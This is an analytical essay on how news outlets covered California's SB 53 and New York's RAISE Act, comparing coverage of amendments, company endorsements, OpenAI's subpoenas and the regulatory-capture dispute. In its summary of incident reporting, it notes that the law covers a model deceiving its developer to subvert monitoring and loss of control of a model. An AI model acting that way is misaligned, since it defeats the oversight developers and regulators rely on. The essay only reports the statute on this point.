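# News coverage of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

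## The two laws and how news coverage can be judged

In 2025 California and New York passed the first two US state laws on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced general AI models. California's is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes materially to mass death or injury, or to at least a billion dollars of damage. Both rely mainly on disclosure, requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. News coverage of the two laws followed a bitter fight in 2024 over an earlier California bill, SB 1047. Whether coverage of the 2025 laws was calmer and less polarized depends partly on what the laws contain and partly on how "calmer" is defined.

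### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm. They would also have needed a way to switch those models off. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit from 2026, according to its digest in the legislative database of the news organisation CalMatters. The law firm Pillsbury put the threshold at $100 million in training costs and the maximum penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

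Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he left room to sign a different bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

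That same month he asked three scholars for a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no side on any bill. They argued for "trust but verify", in which the state makes companies publish information about their systems, protects whistleblowers, collects reports of harm and gives outside evaluators legal protection to check companies' claims. They defended thresholds such as computing power as imperfect but necessary, provided officials could revise them.

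Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report existed, and amended it on 8 July, three weeks after the report came out. By September, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were describing the bill, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. Several of the findings at the start of the statute repeat the report's principles almost word for word.

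The enacted law does less to meet the "verify" half. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement in response to opposition. The enacted law also applies to models based on computing power and to developers based on revenue, which is close to the approach Newsom had criticized a year earlier. Legislators acknowledged this difficulty in the statute, finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that another law may then be needed.

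### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced on the legislative tracking site GovBuddy (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

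Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally.

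SB 53 sets no standard that a framework has to meet, so a company could in principle publish a weak one. But once a company has published a framework, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own rules. A news story that calls SB 53 a pure disclosure law leaves out this enforcement power, and a story that describes it as a set of state safety standards is even less accurate.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority such as the police. The definition is narrow, in that theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed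 to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The state keeps these reports confidential, and they are exempt from California's public records law, as are whistleblower reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to the state. Starting in 2027, officials will publish anonymized yearly summaries. Journalists assessing whether the law works can read the companies' frameworks but cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request.

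Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the act, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Specialists sometimes described the protection too broadly. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, wrote that the act also protects contractors, although legislators had removed contractors from the bill before the final vote.

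Penalties reach $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it does not cover a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident, even though the same 15-day deadline applies.

### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. That version differed substantially from SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul later obtained changes that brought it close to the California law. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, treats the scope of the two final laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers.

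The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. California's law uses revenue instead, so a rich start-up with almost no revenue could fall under New York's heaviest duties and escape California's. The New York bill also covered smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

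Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls or a model acting on its own initiative qualified even if no one was injured, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

The bill also barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars of damage. SB 1047 had contained much the same ban. So in June 2025 the RAISE Act was more than a transparency bill, the usual term for a bill that mainly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, without prescribing technical measures or adding liability.

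The RAISE Act did not contain an audit requirement, but eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the bill's demands. The article probably relied on an out-of-date draft, since Bommasani and colleagues had described audits as part of bills then under consideration in Illinois and New York. Such mistakes are common in coverage of legislation, but this one would lead readers to think the bill was much closer to SB 1047 than it was.

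### The federal dispute and the order of events

Much of the AI industry wanted federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. The industry usually makes the patchwork argument, which is that differing state laws burden companies and only a national rule is workable. California's legislators accepted a version of this argument for local government, since SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject.

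In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December President Donald Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States with laws identified as onerous risked losing some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so both laws survived it, but every later story about them was written under the threat of federal action.

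When Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote that California could shape policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

Secondary sources disagree about the date of SB 53's final vote. *CA SB53* (2025), from the legislative database LegiScan, lists the same Senate roll call under both 12 and 13 September. According to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate held the final vote on 13 September, accepting the Assembly's amendments. The summary covers both days in a single entry, which probably caused the confusion.

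- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **7 January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53.
- **March 2025:** Bores and Gounardes introduce the RAISE Act.
- **28 May 2025:** California's Senate passes an early version of SB 53, 37–0.
- **June 2025:** New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; on 17 June Newsom's working group publishes its final report.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate strikes the moratorium on state AI laws.
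- **12 September 2025:** California's Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7.
- **13 September 2025:** The state Senate gives final approval, 29–8.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a year to the day after the veto.
- **November 2025:** A super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, names Bores as its first target.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws.
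- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act, on the date given by Kris Yotam's wiki in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **June 2026:** Bores loses a Democratic primary for Congress.
- **1 January 2027:** The RAISE Act takes effect.

### Frames, contests and the range of voices

Framing is the best-known concept media scholars use to describe coverage more exactly than by an impression of its tone. Robert Entman's *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment, a remedy, or some combination of these.

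SB 53 fits at least two frames. In one, the problem is that companies build dangerous systems in secret, the cause is a lack of oversight, and the remedy is disclosure. In another, the problem is a patchwork of state rules, the cause is overeager legislators, and the remedy is a national law. A reporter can get every fact right in either frame. Entman stressed that omissions matter as much as inclusions, and knowing the statutes makes omissions easier to spot. For example, a story on the patchwork argument might never mention that SB 53 exempts nearly every company in the state, and that omission would be part of its frame.

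The strategy frame presents policy as a contest, with winners, losers and tactics. In *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997), Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson found that strategy coverage made people more cynical about politics than issue coverage did. Their experiments used news about a mayoral election and the health-care reform debate of the early 1990s. Strategy coverage can be appropriate when the news is about a contest, such as a super PAC's effort to defeat a legislator. It is harder to defend when a story reports the passage of a law without explaining what the law does.

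In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Lance Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis, which is that journalists tie the range of views in the news to the range of views in mainstream government debate. He tested it on the *New York Times*' coverage of US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua during the 1980s, and opposing opinion in the paper rose and fell with opposition in Congress. For frontier AI, the powerful actors have to include the companies, which hold much of the technical knowledge and lobby on the bills. If the hypothesis is right, quieter coverage of SB 53 might show only that the people reporters usually quote had less to fight about, because legislators had repeatedly narrowed the bill to answer its opponents.

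"Calmer" runs together three questions, and a story can score differently on each.

News coverage can be judged by how heated its headlines, verbs and adjectives are. It matters whether the strong language is the reporter's own or quoted. Describing an angry press release in neutral language doesn't make an article heated, but the reporter is responsible for choosing to quote the release's angriest line.

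News coverage can be judged partly by whom it shows in conflict. Different stories can present the same law as a dispute between California's government and the technology industry, between two AI companies, or between a state and the White House. This choice can change what readers think is at stake, even when the language is no stronger. A story about two rival companies may also leave out the legislators who wrote the bill or the public it is supposed to protect.

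Coverage is polarized when outlets and the people they quote divide by party, and how heated a debate is says little about that. SB 1047 produced a fierce argument that ended when a Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's bill. Officials did not divide neatly by party in 2025 either. Republicans held ten of the forty seats in California's Senate, so the 37–0 vote in May needed at least seven of them. Two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were among the New York Senate sponsors of the RAISE Act, and senators of both parties rejected the federal moratorium. Trump's executive order made a party split more plausible, but it came late in the year. Under Bennett's hypothesis, coverage of SB 53 in September 2025 should have shown little division by party however reporters went about their work, so finding little would be weak evidence that they had shown restraint.

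## How reporters covered company support for and opposition to SB 53

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature's final vote, and was the first large AI developer to do so. Reporting on the companies' positions that month was mostly subdued. The angrier stories appeared in October, after Newsom had signed the bill, and were more about quarrels among companies, campaigners and the White House than about the law.

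### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) supported the bill with reservations. The company wrote that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on any. It thought that the bill's computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. It wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, but it wanted a law because competition might otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

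The complaint about updating the rules came just after legislators removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the bill covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they replaced it with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. They had also just dropped the independent audits. Anthropic did not list their removal among the bill's weaknesses, and it praised the bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice.

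KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the same day. The headline, *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, emphasized a local company and the previous year's veto. Amodei said Anthropic "actually already does" the kind of testing and disclosure the bill requires. He also thought the bill could go further, but KQED did not explain how, and it left out the company's preference for federal rules. It called the endorsement "a big win for Wiener" and described his opponents only as large business and tech groups. The otherwise informative piece slightly adopted the strategy frame here, telling readers who was ahead but not who the opponents were or what they wanted. KQED also wrote that the bill would protect whistleblowers at AI companies of any size, but it covers only certain safety staff at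 frontier developers.

Ticong (2025), in *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, did report Anthropic's preference for federal rules. The article, published by the technology trade site eWeek two days after the endorsement, also said that Anthropic already followed such practices and wanted its rivals to follow them too. It mentioned no opponents and none of the three weaknesses. It gave the maximum penalty as $10 million, although legislators had already cut it to $1 million. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* covered the weaknesses better, listing the complaints about the computing threshold and testing among its key points.

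KQED, Ticong and Maginative all reported that SB 53 largely codified what companies already did. Wiener's office promoted the bill on the same basis in *What They Are Saying*, a press release issued while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, which described SB 53 as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. KQED and Ticong treated this as a sign that the bill was reasonable. The same fact could have supported a more sceptical story, in which the bill would change little, or in which Anthropic stood to gain from a rule that it already met and its competitors would have to follow.

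The sceptical story also has limits. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy, noted that most of the affected companies already published such documents, though inconsistently. If so, the law would place little extra burden on Anthropic's rivals either. It would mainly stop the companies, including Anthropic, from abandoning the practice or ignoring their own policies.

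### OpenAI's letter and the trade groups

OpenAI had set out its position a month earlier. Its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom on 11 August in a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which did not name SB 53. Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI would probably have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

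The proposal would also have removed much of SB 53's benefit to the public, since the bill mainly requires companies to publish information. Transformer pointed out that the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits), but not to publish them in full.

In its post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) made the patchwork argument, citing about 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year, and asked California to "lead the way" in harmonizing its rules with national and global standards. The trade press echoed that wording, as in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025). But OpenAI was asking California to accept other governments' frameworks in place of its own, which is hard to reconcile with that headline.

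Transformer went to the other extreme and described the proposal as a "free pass" to ignore California's rules. It quoted Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, who called the company's position "very disingenuous", and an OpenAI employee who had privately posted their unease. But it also quoted the central request at length, so readers could judge the description for themselves. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, summarized the letter as saying that companies complying with federal or international frameworks should count as compliant in California. Lehane had proposed a weaker condition, under which a company would only have had to sign such a framework.

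Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53 was disputed. After the final vote, Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* accurately reported that OpenAI had signalled opposition to California's plans without naming the bill. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company had opposed the bill and described its submission as comments on harmonization, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He was right in the formal sense that the Assembly committee's summary of positions does not list OpenAI as an opponent. But OpenAI had resisted the bill by asking for a way around its main requirements.

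Trade groups' positions on the bill varied more than these stories showed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed. It listed the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as "oppose unless amended", which left room for negotiation. Committee staff added that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes to the bill. Gizmodo reported that the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress (which it called the "Chamber for Progress") opposed the bill, and that their members included Amazon, Google and Meta. It did not explain the groups' objections.

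Opponents were arguing in public less than they had in 2024. Transformer named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the loud critics of SB 1047. Citing unnamed sources ("we're told"), it reported that the industry was now taking its complaints about SB 53 to Wiener's office more often than to the opinion pages. The complaints were that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to the patchwork of state laws. If those sources were right, reporters in September had few angry statements to quote, which partly explains the mild tone of their stories.

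### The comparison with California's environmental review law

In a column for the news site Semafor, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that OpenAI had warned lawmakers they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation" with SB 53. The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents of new housing have often used it to delay projects in court. Albergotti argued that CEQA had once looked simple but ended up holding the state back, and that AI companies saw SB 53 as the first step toward the same result.

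The comparison to CEQA fits the text of the bill badly. CEQA can delay a building because an agency has to approve it and outsiders can sue over the agency's review. Under SB 53, no agency approves a model. The developer publishes a report before or at the time of release, and can include it in a system card (a longer version of a model card) that it might have published anyway. Competitors and campaign groups can't sue for the bill's penalties, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July, before OpenAI sent its letter. SB 53 also overrides local rules, which removes one possible source of delay.

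That leaves Albergotti's worry about later laws. It had some support in July, when the bill still let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators had removed this power by the time the column appeared, so any wider law would need another vote. The bill's text can't refute a prediction about future legislatures, but Albergotti offered little evidence for this one beyond what had happened to housing.

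He also applied the comparison to the industry as a whole. In his letter, Lehane had raised CEQA at the end of a passage about small developers and start-ups, which he wanted the state to exempt. By September the bill exempted such companies from its main duties. The column also changed a word of the quotation (Lehane wrote "for AI innovation") and said OpenAI had warned lawmakers, when Lehane had addressed the governor.

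Semafor did label the piece as a view, and Albergotti summarized Anthropic's case in the section its format reserves for disagreement. He correctly noted that SB 53 was more modest than the bill Newsom had vetoed. He also linked to a Chamber of Progress analyst who argued that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and lacked clear standards. This criticism is more exact than the CEQA comparison. SB 53 does punish failures to disclose and sets no standard for frameworks, although the lack of a standard helps companies as much as it troubles them.

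### How outlets reported the amendments

Legislators rewrote SB 53 several times during the summer. In July, they added independent audits proposed by the Assembly's privacy committee, with a late start to give an auditing industry time to grow. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in secret which bills go forward, released the bill on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and more changes followed on 5 September. The final bill did not include the audits.

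Within about a week of the auditors' removal from the bill, Transformer reported that enforcement without them was more "trust" than "verify", because catching a company that broke its own policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The article said the bill was still useful because published safety policies could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development, even though the bill itself created no new liability.

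Just after Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press published a long article, mostly about what legislators had traded away. It called the loss of the audits a "major last-minute deletion" and noted that developers need to report the theft of model weights only if someone is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the paper this mattered because someone with full control of a stolen model could train its safeguards away. The paper also asked who had written the amendments. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer these questions". But his communications director, Erik Mebust, confirmed that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet.

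This was the most probing reporting on the amendments, but it had faults. The paper calculated a penalty of $20,000 per life by dividing the $1 million maximum by 50 deaths, although the penalty is for breaking the disclosure rules, such as failing to report an incident, and a company whose model caused deaths could still face ordinary lawsuits. The article also dated an executive order punishing states for their AI laws to July, but Trump signed his order on the subject in December. Its flattering comparison with New York's bill soon went out of date, when Hochul rewrote that bill.

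Gizmodo described the bill as "dulled". It mentioned that SB 1047's kill switch was gone and that smaller companies now had lighter duties, partly at the industry's request. It did not mention the audit requirement, which legislators had just removed and which was the only provision that would have forced companies to let outsiders check their work. It also said in its opening paragraph that AI companies would have to "submit to new safety tests", which SB 53 does not require, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the state would test models.

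KQED covered the changes in half a sentence, writing that legislators had narrowed the bill the week before to apply only to large AI programs. Its text did not say that any company had influenced the changes, but the word "narrowed" linked to a subscribers-only Politico story whose web address refers to apparent input from OpenAI and others.

| Story | Mentions that companies already did much of this | Mentions the removal of audits | Opponents or critics it names |
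|---|---|---|---|
| KQED | Yes | No | None from industry |
| Ticong | Yes | No | None |
| Transformer | Yes | Yes | OpenAI, and several groups that fought SB 1047 |
| Albergotti | Yes | No | OpenAI, Chamber of Progress |
| Gizmodo | No | No | OpenAI, Consumer Technology Association, Chamber of Progress |
| San Francisco Public Press | No | Yes | OpenAI, California Chamber of Commerce |

Legislators amended SB 53 to answer its opponents, and those changes, including dropping the audits, are a large part of why the fight was quieter than in 2024. Someone who read only KQED, Ticong or Gizmodo would have seen a major AI company accepting regulation without learning what the legislature had given up.

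### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, was another sponsor of SB 53. In August 2025, while the bill was still in the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was challenging the company's plans to restructure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

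The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoenas in September, and Gizmodo relayed its story under a web address that includes the words "conspiracy brained" and "sues nonprofits", although OpenAI had not sued them. The subpoenas drew wider attention on 10 October, when Calvin accused OpenAI on X of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Goldman (2025) reported the accusation for Fortune in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Calvin told her he had waited until Newsom signed SB 53 because he had not wanted the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting".

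His answer matters for judging how calm the coverage was, because it shows that one of the bill's main backers withheld most of a dramatic story about the best-known AI company for two months. He expected reporters to focus on the conflict instead of the bill, and the October coverage suggests he was right. Goldman's long article had only one sentence on what the law contained, which is reasonable in a report about subpoenas but would have been a loss while legislators were still deciding.

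The central factual question is what OpenAI asked for. *OpenAI #15*, an issue of the commentator's newsletter thezvi with "Paranoid Lawfare" in its title, quotes a news report listing requests about Musk's role in founding Encode and about communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Those requests are clearly related to the lawsuit. Calvin alleged that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about SB 53, which are much less related to it. Goldman reported that demand as a fact, while The Decoder attributed it to Calvin. Neither article quotes the request, although Kwon had posted an excerpt of the subpoena.

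Both included OpenAI's reply. Kwon argued that Encode's support for Musk and its incomplete disclosure of funding raised "legitimate questions", that subpoenas are routine in litigation, and that it is standard for a sheriff's deputy to deliver them. Both also quoted Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". His dissent made it harder to read the dispute as a simple clash between the company and its enemies. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), published in Puck, was less neutral about Kwon, with a photo caption stating that he "downplayed" the subpoenas.

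On 15 October, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas from OpenAI. The range of recipients weakens the link to SB 53. The San Francisco Foundation, a recipient that spoke to NBC, had criticized OpenAI over the fate of its charitable assets. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, believed the timing was related to the company's restructuring. OpenAI seems to have pursued critics of its corporate plans, including Encode. The Decoder's opening sentence describes the recipients as groups pushing for stricter AI regulation, which makes the bill look more central to the subpoenas than the evidence supports.

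### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that would suit it and burden smaller rivals. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature".

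*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), a Bloomberg bulletin of a few lines, reported the charge without a reply. Clark then told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* and eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* both included his response. Fortune's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei himself rejected the charge a week later and claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance.

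SB 53's history gives some support to what Sacks alleged. Anthropic helped draft the bill, endorsed rules that matched its own practices, and wrote openly of wanting a "level playing field". But the law reserves its main duties for the largest developers, and the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that met its thresholds. A start-up that never trains a frontier model has no duties under the law. Anthropic had also asked legislators for more demanding disclosure, which would have bound Anthropic too. Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general, so SB 53 cannot settle the matter, but it is a poor example of a law that damages start-ups. Amodei had anticipated the accusation in September, when he told KQED that Anthropic did not want anyone even to accuse it of stifling competition, and gave this as a reason for liking a bill that treated large and small companies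 differently.

Reporters used more heated language in these stories than in September's. In Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*, Sacks "took a swing" at Clark, "lambasted" Anthropic and "fired back". In Nolan's headline, Amodei drags Vance "into the fray". 404 Media's headline, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, uses the vocabulary of the culture war. The conflict was now between a White House official and an AI company, and Lee's (2025) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, traced it to months of growing frustration. This was closer to a partisan division than anything in the September coverage, but the division was over Anthropic and came two weeks after the bill had become law. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that Sacks, who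 had by then left his White House post, was still repeating the charge on his podcast in August 2026.

### Whose interests readers heard about

Nearly everyone reporters quoted about SB 53 had a stake in it, but the reporters disclosed these stakes unevenly. KQED and Ticong did not mention that Anthropic had given technical help with the bill it was endorsing. Pietsch identified Sacks only as the White House's AI czar, while The Decoder, Quartz, 404 Media and Lee noted that he was also a venture capitalist, which was relevant to his complaint about harm to start-ups.

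Reporters treated campaigners for the bill more gently than they treated the companies. Transformer quoted Calvin dismissing the bill's critics and described Encode as an advocacy nonprofit, but did not say that the group was a sponsor of SB 53. It also quoted Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media on Newsom's need for money from the tech industry, without mentioning that Common Sense Media supported the bill, as the Assembly committee had recorded in July. The San Francisco Public Press identified Woodside as a representative of a sponsor. But it cited a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity, in which 70 percent of Californians favoured strong AI laws, without noting that TechEquity Action had backed SB 53.

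Ticong quoted Helen Toner's comment to NBC News that transparency had more consensus behind it than most AI policy ideas, and identified her only as being at Georgetown University. When Goldman quoted Toner in October, she explained that Toner had left OpenAI's board after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive. Both descriptions are true, but Goldman's helps readers weigh Toner's views on companies policing themselves.

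eWeek opened Ticong's article with a notice that it may earn money when readers click on links to its partners. Readers cannot tell from this general notice whether any AI company is a partner.

OpenAI defended the subpoenas by questioning who funds its critics. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of evading that question and suggested that their backers might hold shares in competitors. Reporters had reason to ask who funds Encode, since it had sponsored a state law, however heavy-handed the subpoenas were. Goldman and The Decoder both reported Calvin's denial that Musk funds Encode, but neither named anyone who does.

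## How Newsom's signature and the law's first year were reported

Most reporters who covered Newsom's signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025 wrote short, even-tempered stories that described the law as a compromise. They explained what companies would have to disclose, and nearly all mentioned his veto of an earlier bill the year before. They wrote much less about how the state would enforce the law, and few gave an example of the disasters it aims to prevent.

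### What kind of danger the law addresses

The Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025), which the trade site Broadband Breakfast republished, opened by saying that the law aims to stop people from using powerful models to build a bioweapon or shut down a bank system. This is a fair account of the law's purpose, although SB 53 pursues it only indirectly. The article also gave the law's threshold for a catastrophe and explained that computing power is an imperfect way to identify the most capable models.

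Only two other reports, out of eleven from the week of the signing, named a specific harm. Courthouse News Service's *California governor approves AI law requiring safeguards from developers* (2025) cited the working group's warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, in the Los Angeles Times, gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of incidents that companies must report. Those examples make the reporting duty sound broader than it is, because most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm.

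The other reporters either used general phrases such as "catastrophic events" or didn't describe the danger at all. In Entman's terms, they presented a remedy without defining the problem.

The governor's press release made it hard to tell that SB 53 is about mass deaths and billion-dollar disasters. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described the law as designed to "enhance online safety", a phrase that usually refers to harassment, scams or content harmful to children. JURIST's *California governor signs into law historic AI bill* (2025) repeated the phrase in its first sentence and added that the law protects "the freedom and safety of internet users".

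### The New York Times and KQED on the industry

The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025), as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald printed it, predicted that SB 53 would escalate the tech industry's "war" against state regulation of AI. It reported that Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had warned that state laws would overburden AI companies, and that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged $200 million the month before to two super PACs that would support AI-friendly politicians.

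KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gave nearly the opposite impression. It quoted a Meta spokesperson calling the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation and covered the bill's opponents only in the last two paragraphs.

Both accounts of Meta can be accurate, because the Times reported the company's view of state AI laws in general and KQED reported its response to one law, which legislators had narrowed. A company can spend money to elect politicians who would block state rules and still speak politely about a state rule it finds acceptable. Meta also gave up nothing by complimenting the law, because Newsom had already signed it.

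The Times story did not mention that Anthropic had supported the bill or that Newsom had vetoed a stronger one, so its readers could not tell that this "sweeping" law was the milder of the two. The Hawaii paper may have written the "sweeping" headline itself and may have shortened the story. KQED reported the veto and Anthropic's support, but not that large companies were putting money into elections and pressing Congress to override state laws.

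"War" is the reporter's own word, and a heated one, though the $200 million gives it some support. The prediction was also partly right, since a super PAC named its first target in November, although that fight was over New York's bill. But Newsom's signature can't have prompted the pledges from Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, because they made them before he signed SB 53.

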